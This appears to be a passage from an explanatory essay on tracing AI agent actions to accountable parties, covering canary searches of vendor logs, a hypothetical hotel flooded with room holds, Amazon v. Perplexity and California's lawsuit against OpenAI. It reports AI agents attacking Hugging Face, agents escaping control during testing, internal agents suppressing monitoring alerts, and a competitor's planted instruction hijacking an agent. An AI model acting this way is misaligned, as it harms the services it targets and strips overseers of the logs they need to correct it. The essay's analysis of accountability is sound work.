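The authorised party could also plant a second combination if the agent kept talking. If chance matches were independent, only about two of the 150 unrelated sessions would also match the second combination, while the right session would have about a 93% chance of matching both. In practice, chance matches wouldn't be fully independent, since a customer with an unusual writing style might match twice.

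The content of the sessions could settle the matter faster. If the search concerned the hotel, perhaps only one matching session would include a command to hold a room there, which would be much stronger evidence than the match itself. But to find it, someone at the AI company, or another AI model, would have to look through the private sessions of about 150 uninvolved customers.

### Why watermarks can't name the account

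A vendor could watermark everything its model writes, but Chocron and colleagues argue that this sends the signal in the wrong direction. The watermark goes out from the vendor with the text, and somebody who detects it can at best learn which model wrote the text, when thousands of customers may use that model. Only the vendor can connect a session to an account, and to find the session it needs something that the authorised party can describe and that also appears in the vendor's log. A canary provides this because it starts with the authorised party and ends up in the log.

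This is a good argument against watermarks that are the same for every customer. It is less convincing against watermarks in general, because a vendor could hide a different code in each account's output, much as AgentMark hides an identifier in an agent's choices. But the hotel received only short, standard requests, which left hardly any room for a watermark.

A long email from an agent may be traceable without a watermark or a canary. The vendor's log includes the model's replies as well as its inputs, so the vendor could search it for a distinctive sentence from the email. This would work only if the operator's software sent the text unchanged.

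### Where the vendor's logs run out

All these searches depend on the vendor being willing to run them. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches honestly and doesn't warn the operator. That is more plausible when the operator is an ordinary customer than when it is the vendor itself, as in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did cooperate in that case. It selected most of the transcripts for Wijk and colleagues with a text search for the name of the message board's folder, which found transcripts from 1,196 agents. Searching for actions within a period of a few minutes would have been harder, because the transcripts didn't record when each action took place.

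The vendor also has to keep its logs long enough for someone to request them. If the hotel waits until June to complain about a booking made in December, the logs of the relevant sessions may be gone. Some vendors have offered business customers contracts under which the vendor keeps no logs of prompts and replies. Longer storage would help investigators, but it would also put more private conversations at risk.

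A government could use the protocol for surveillance by putting an unusual phrase on an opposition website, then asking vendors which accounts' agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to check who is asking, limit the number of requests and keep a record of each one. These rules would stop a stranger from misusing the search, but they would be less help in a country where the police could lawfully make the same request.

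Finally, the search can't find an agent whose model runs on the operator's own machines, because no vendor has a log of it. Chocron and colleagues argue that many malicious operators will keep using hosted models because they are more capable and convenient. An open-weight model can also leave a vendor log if the operator rents access to it from a hosting company. But operators can run a capable model themselves, as Hugging Face did when it responded to the intrusion. When hosted models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, the company ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure, and none of the attack data left its systems. An attacker with enough hardware could keep its data private in the same way.

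## Who answers for an action that is hard to trace

Suppose the AI company searches its logs and tells the hotel that the 40 holds came from the travel start-up's account. The owner now knows whom to call, but the start-up may not have caused the problem, and even if it did, it may not owe the hotel any money.

### Cause, source, liability and repair

When a driver backs into a parked car, one person usually causes the damage, gets identified by a number plate and pays for the repair. With an agent, these roles can fall to different parties. In the hotel case, they depend on why the agent held 40 rooms:

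| | A bug repeated the request | A competitor planted an instruction | The traveller asked for 40 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the holds | Start-up | Competitor, through the start-up's agent | Traveller |
| Whom the signature identifies | Start-up | Start-up | Start-up |
| Who might owe the hotel money | Start-up | Competitor, perhaps the start-up | Traveller, perhaps the start-up |
| Who can release the rooms on Friday | Hotel or start-up | Hotel or start-up | Hotel or start-up |

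The signature identifies the start-up, whatever the cause. The hotel can release the rooms on Friday without knowing who sent the requests. But by Sunday nobody can sell Saturday's rooms, so the only remedy left is compensation.

The person who causes a loss is also not always the one who is liable for it. An employer often has to pay for an accident that an employee causes at work. In other cases, someone can cause a loss and owe nothing. The hotel let anyone hold a room for 24 hours without paying and set no limit, so a court might find that nobody broke any rule.

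Several parties can stop the agent. The start-up can end a single run. The AI company can suspend the start-up's account, and the cloud provider can shut down its servers, but either step would also cut off the start-up's other customers. Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose adding controls beforehand, through a "traffic light" system that authorises tasks in stages according to their risk, and a list in law of acts that nobody may delegate to an agent.

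### Does identification lead to accountability?

One argument for agent identifiers is that if we can identify the agent, someone will be accountable. This is true only if:

- the identifier leads to a person or a company;
- that party is responsible for what went wrong;
- the law gives the victim a claim against it; and
- the victim can reach it and collect the money.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that agents can't pay damages or appear in court. An agent's identifier therefore has to lead to a person or organization that can. In the hotel case, the identifier `run-7730` leads to the traveller only through the start-up's records. The domain `travel.example` leads to whoever registered it, perhaps under a false name.

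Several parties may also share responsibility. The start-up could have capped the number of holds, the model may have misread the task, and the hotel offered free holds to strangers. California's Supreme Court faced similar uncertainty in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion who couldn't prove which of them had hit him. The court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. The hotel could try the same argument if the start-up and the AI company blamed each other, but it would need to sue both and show that both had been careless.

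Even a company that admits its role may owe nothing. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to fit AI agents into agency law, product liability, contracts or statutes. Agency law covers one party acting on behalf of another, so a court would have to decide whether "find me a cheap room" authorized 40 holds. Product liability mostly deals with injuries and damaged property, and the hotel has suffered neither. The hotel's booking terms didn't limit holds, so they don't help it. Legislators could decide by statute which party pays.

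Finally, the hotel has to collect. If it lost €3,000, a lawyer could easily cost more than that. The start-up might also be in another country or out of business. An identifier makes it cheaper to find the defendant but doesn't reduce the other costs.

Amazon had none of these practical difficulties when it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent. It knew which company had made the agent and could afford the lawyers.

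### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step. The browser itself fetches Amazon's pages.

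Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, but Perplexity went ahead. The two companies mainly disagreed about identification, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). Amazon wanted Comet to send a user-agent string that showed when the agent was active, so that Amazon could block it, but Perplexity chose not to send one.

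Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order keeping the agent out of the store during the case. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Chesney considered it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

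On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. To keep it, Amazon had to show that it was likely to prove that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The judges decided that Amazon would probably fail to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers.

The judges first found that only the user's browser, and not Perplexity's servers, communicated directly with Amazon's servers. They then considered whether Perplexity had gained access by using the Assistant as its instrument. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." In their view, the user accessed Amazon's site with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not access it merely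 by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were guilty of unauthorised access, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an agent. They rejected the California claim because it also depended on who gained access.

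Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade them either. They reasoned that customers who found the shopping experience worse would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. They also found little evidence of a security risk. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm Bristows, raises the question of whether they would have taken that risk more seriously had the attack on Hugging Face happened before the hearing.

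Amazon petitioned the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" for agents (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The missing user-agent string had little effect on the result. It might have mattered more to whether Amazon had authorised the visits, but the judges didn't need to decide that once they concluded that Perplexity probably wasn't the visitor.

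### What the Ninth Circuit left undecided

The August ruling dealt only with a temporary order, so Amazon's lawsuit continues. The judges also wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's property and can include overloading a server.

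In a footnote, the judges wrote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. But IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to the users who deploy them. Amazon's clearest contract claim may therefore be against its own customers, whom it presumably doesn't want to sue.

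The result could also be different for an agent that runs on a company's servers and contacts the website directly, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The travel start-up's agent works this way, but the hotel would still have a weak case under the CFAA because its booking page is open to everyone. In an earlier LinkedIn case, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from a website was not unauthorised access.

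Wilson Sonsini advises companies that run agents to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other people's websites. If many companies follow this advice, more agents will run inside users' browsers, where websites have the most trouble detecting them. The ruling could therefore give companies a legal reason to build agents that are harder to identify.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August ruling depended on a technical description of Comet, so an error in that description could matter a great deal.

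Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new agent, and complained that it didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon did not need a court's permission to block it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's terms. About three weeks later, Meta apparently began signing a small share of Muse's requests, though there is no evidence that the block was the reason. A small hotel that turned away an agent would have much less influence on the agent's maker.

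### California v. OpenAI

In the other big case of 2026, nobody disputes whose agents acted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their task.

It is harder to say who authorised the attack on Hugging Face. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected, outsiders directed the company's agent at their targets, but OpenAI's staff had not told their agents to attack Hugging Face. If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held, a prosecutor bringing a CFAA case would have to find a person who intended the break-in, and there may not be one.

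California's lawsuit focuses on OpenAI's own conduct, alleging that the company developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". On this theory, OpenAI could be liable for failing to prevent an attack that nobody at the company wanted.

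California wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI, unless the court's method of counting produced far more violations.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

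The two sides also disagree about evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has yet tested these allegations. But if a state attorney general has trouble getting records from an AI company, the owner of a small hotel can expect more trouble.

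Even a cooperative company may lack the records. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent could therefore have caused a gap in the logs without any cover-up by the company, and a court would have to decide which side the missing records should count against.

### Four rules for when tracing fails

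Tracing can fail at different points. The hotel may trace the action only as far as the cloud provider, or it may identify the start-up but never learn whether the cause was a bug, a hijacking or the traveller. A rule that works well in one case may be useless in the other.

| Rule | Result for the 40 holds | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The operator pays by default | The start-up pays unless it can prove that someone else was responsible | The start-up caps holds and keeps records |
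| Vendors must keep logs and answer requests | The AI company names the start-up's account, but the hotel still has to claim | Vendors check their customers and store more data |
| Courts presume the worst about whoever withheld identification | The start-up has to prove that the holds were legitimate | The start-up signs its requests |
| The receiving service bears the loss | The hotel pays | The hotel asks for deposits or caps holds |

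Some invented numbers show why the choice matters. Suppose the start-up's agent deals with 1,000 hotels, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing €3,000 to runaway holds. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.01 × €3,000 = €30,000 a year.

The start-up could prevent all €30,000 of damage with a cap that costs €2,000 a year. A hotel could install its own cap for €100, but its expected loss is only €30. If the hotels bear the losses, neither side has a financial reason to act.

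If the start-up has to pay for the holds that hotels manage to trace to it, the cap is worth buying when

share of losses traced × €30,000 > €2,000,

that is, when hotels trace and claim more than about 7% of the losses. Tracing can thus fail most of the time and still change the start-up's behaviour. But if each claim costs the hotel more than €3,000 in legal fees, the share may be close to zero however good the identifiers are.

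British traffic law has something like an operator rule. When a camera photographs a speeding car, the police can require its registered keeper to say who was driving, and a keeper who fails to answer can be prosecuted. The start-up is in a similar position to the keeper because it has the traveller's instruction and the record of the run. But an operator rule can't help a hotel that never finds the operator, and it gives dishonest operators another reason to hide. It could also make hotels careless about offering free holds, so a court should reduce the payment to a hotel that took no precautions.

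A duty on vendors would help when the trail stops at the cloud provider. It needs a penalty for vendors that don't answer, since a vendor gains little by exposing a paying customer. Operators could avoid the duty by running open-weight models on their own machines. The duty is weakest when the vendor is the suspect, as in California's lawsuit, because the vendor must then supply evidence against itself.

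Under a presumption, if the start-up had sent its requests unsigned, the court would assume that one agent had made all 40 holds without permission, unless the start-up showed that 40 travellers had each wanted a room. Legislators would have to define "withheld" carefully, because an ordinary browser doesn't sign its requests either. Perplexity's deliberate omission of a user-agent string would be a clearer example of withholding. A presumption also has no effect on an operator that nobody can find.

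Leaving the loss with the hotel is the only rule that needs no tracing, and it is roughly what happens now for small losses. It is reasonable where the receiving service can easily protect itself, for instance by requiring a deposit. It is much harsher on someone who receives a threatening email from an agent and can't protect themselves that way.

The operator rule looks best for losses the size of the hotel's, mainly because the start-up can protect every hotel with a single cap. The duty on vendors makes more sense for serious harm, such as an attack on a hospital, where the cost and intrusion of a search are easier to justify.

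### How media law treats the anonymous uploader

Media law has a similar problem with people who post defamatory claims or fake videos under false names. The EU and California put their labelling duties on companies that authorities can find: the makers of AI generators and, in California from January, large platforms. The labels may help viewers recognise a fake, but they don't compensate the person it shows.

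Countries disagree about who should bear the loss if nobody can find the uploader. In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally prevents victims from suing a platform over what its users post, so the loss usually stays with the victim. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator a defence if somebody else wrote the post. But the operator can lose that defence if the victim can't identify the author and the operator doesn't follow a set complaints procedure. Under that procedure, the operator has to pass the complaint to the author and remove the post if the author doesn't reply. It doesn't have to reveal the author's name without the author's consent.

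A similar rule could work for agents. The start-up could keep the traveller's name private as long as it answered the hotel's complaint and released the rooms, but would become liable itself if it ignored the complaint. The deadline would have to be much shorter than for a defamatory post. Removing a post after several days still limits the damage, but the hotel needs an answer before Saturday night.

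Copyright courts have also had to decide whether the user or the maker of a system is responsible for what it does. The blog internetcases compares the Perplexity ruling with the case of Aereo, whose system retransmitted television broadcasts to individual customers. It concludes that a company can be responsible for a system built to produce an illegal result, even if a customer presses the button. By that reasoning, a company that sold an agent for filling up rival hotels couldn't blame its customers for the holds. The travel start-up would have a better defence, because it sells a tool for finding rooms.

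Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much the maker of an agent helps its users. Past some line the maker becomes the legally relevant actor, but Goldman calls that line "undefined and currently invisible". This uncertainty makes lawsuits expensive for both sides.

### Small developers, anonymity and surveillance

Operator liability is hardest on small developers. With the same invented numbers, a two-person company whose agent deals with ten hotels would expect to pay only €300 a year, but one bad weekend at a large resort could bankrupt it. Insurance would spread the risk, though a company with no track record might pay more than an established one. Legislators could limit what small operators owe, but the hotels would bear the remaining losses. Storing logs and answering legal requests would also be harder for small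 companies that host open-weight models than for OpenAI or Google.

Strict rules would also affect people who aren't selling anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that a broad reading of hacking law would threaten the scrapers, browser extensions and AI tools that journalists and researchers use to study online platforms. Many of these tools depend on volunteers who share access to their accounts. A presumption against unidentified software could cause the same problem, since a platform might treat a researcher's tool differently if the tool were identified. Goldman worries that if websites enforce their contract terms more aggressively, people could accidentally become liable by not checking whether each site allows agents.

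Any rule that rewards identification also adds to the loss of privacy from identifiers. The operator rule reduces privacy less than the others because the start-up can pay the hotel without naming the traveller. But a start-up that has to pay will want to recover the money from the customer who caused the loss, so it may start asking for verified names and card numbers, even though the hotel still wouldn't learn who the traveller is.

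The duty on vendors creates the greatest risk of surveillance, because any business with a complaint could ask for a search of stored conversations. Legislators could limit searches to cases of serious harm and require a court order. The hotel would then get no help from the AI company, which is probably the right result for a loss limited to one Saturday.
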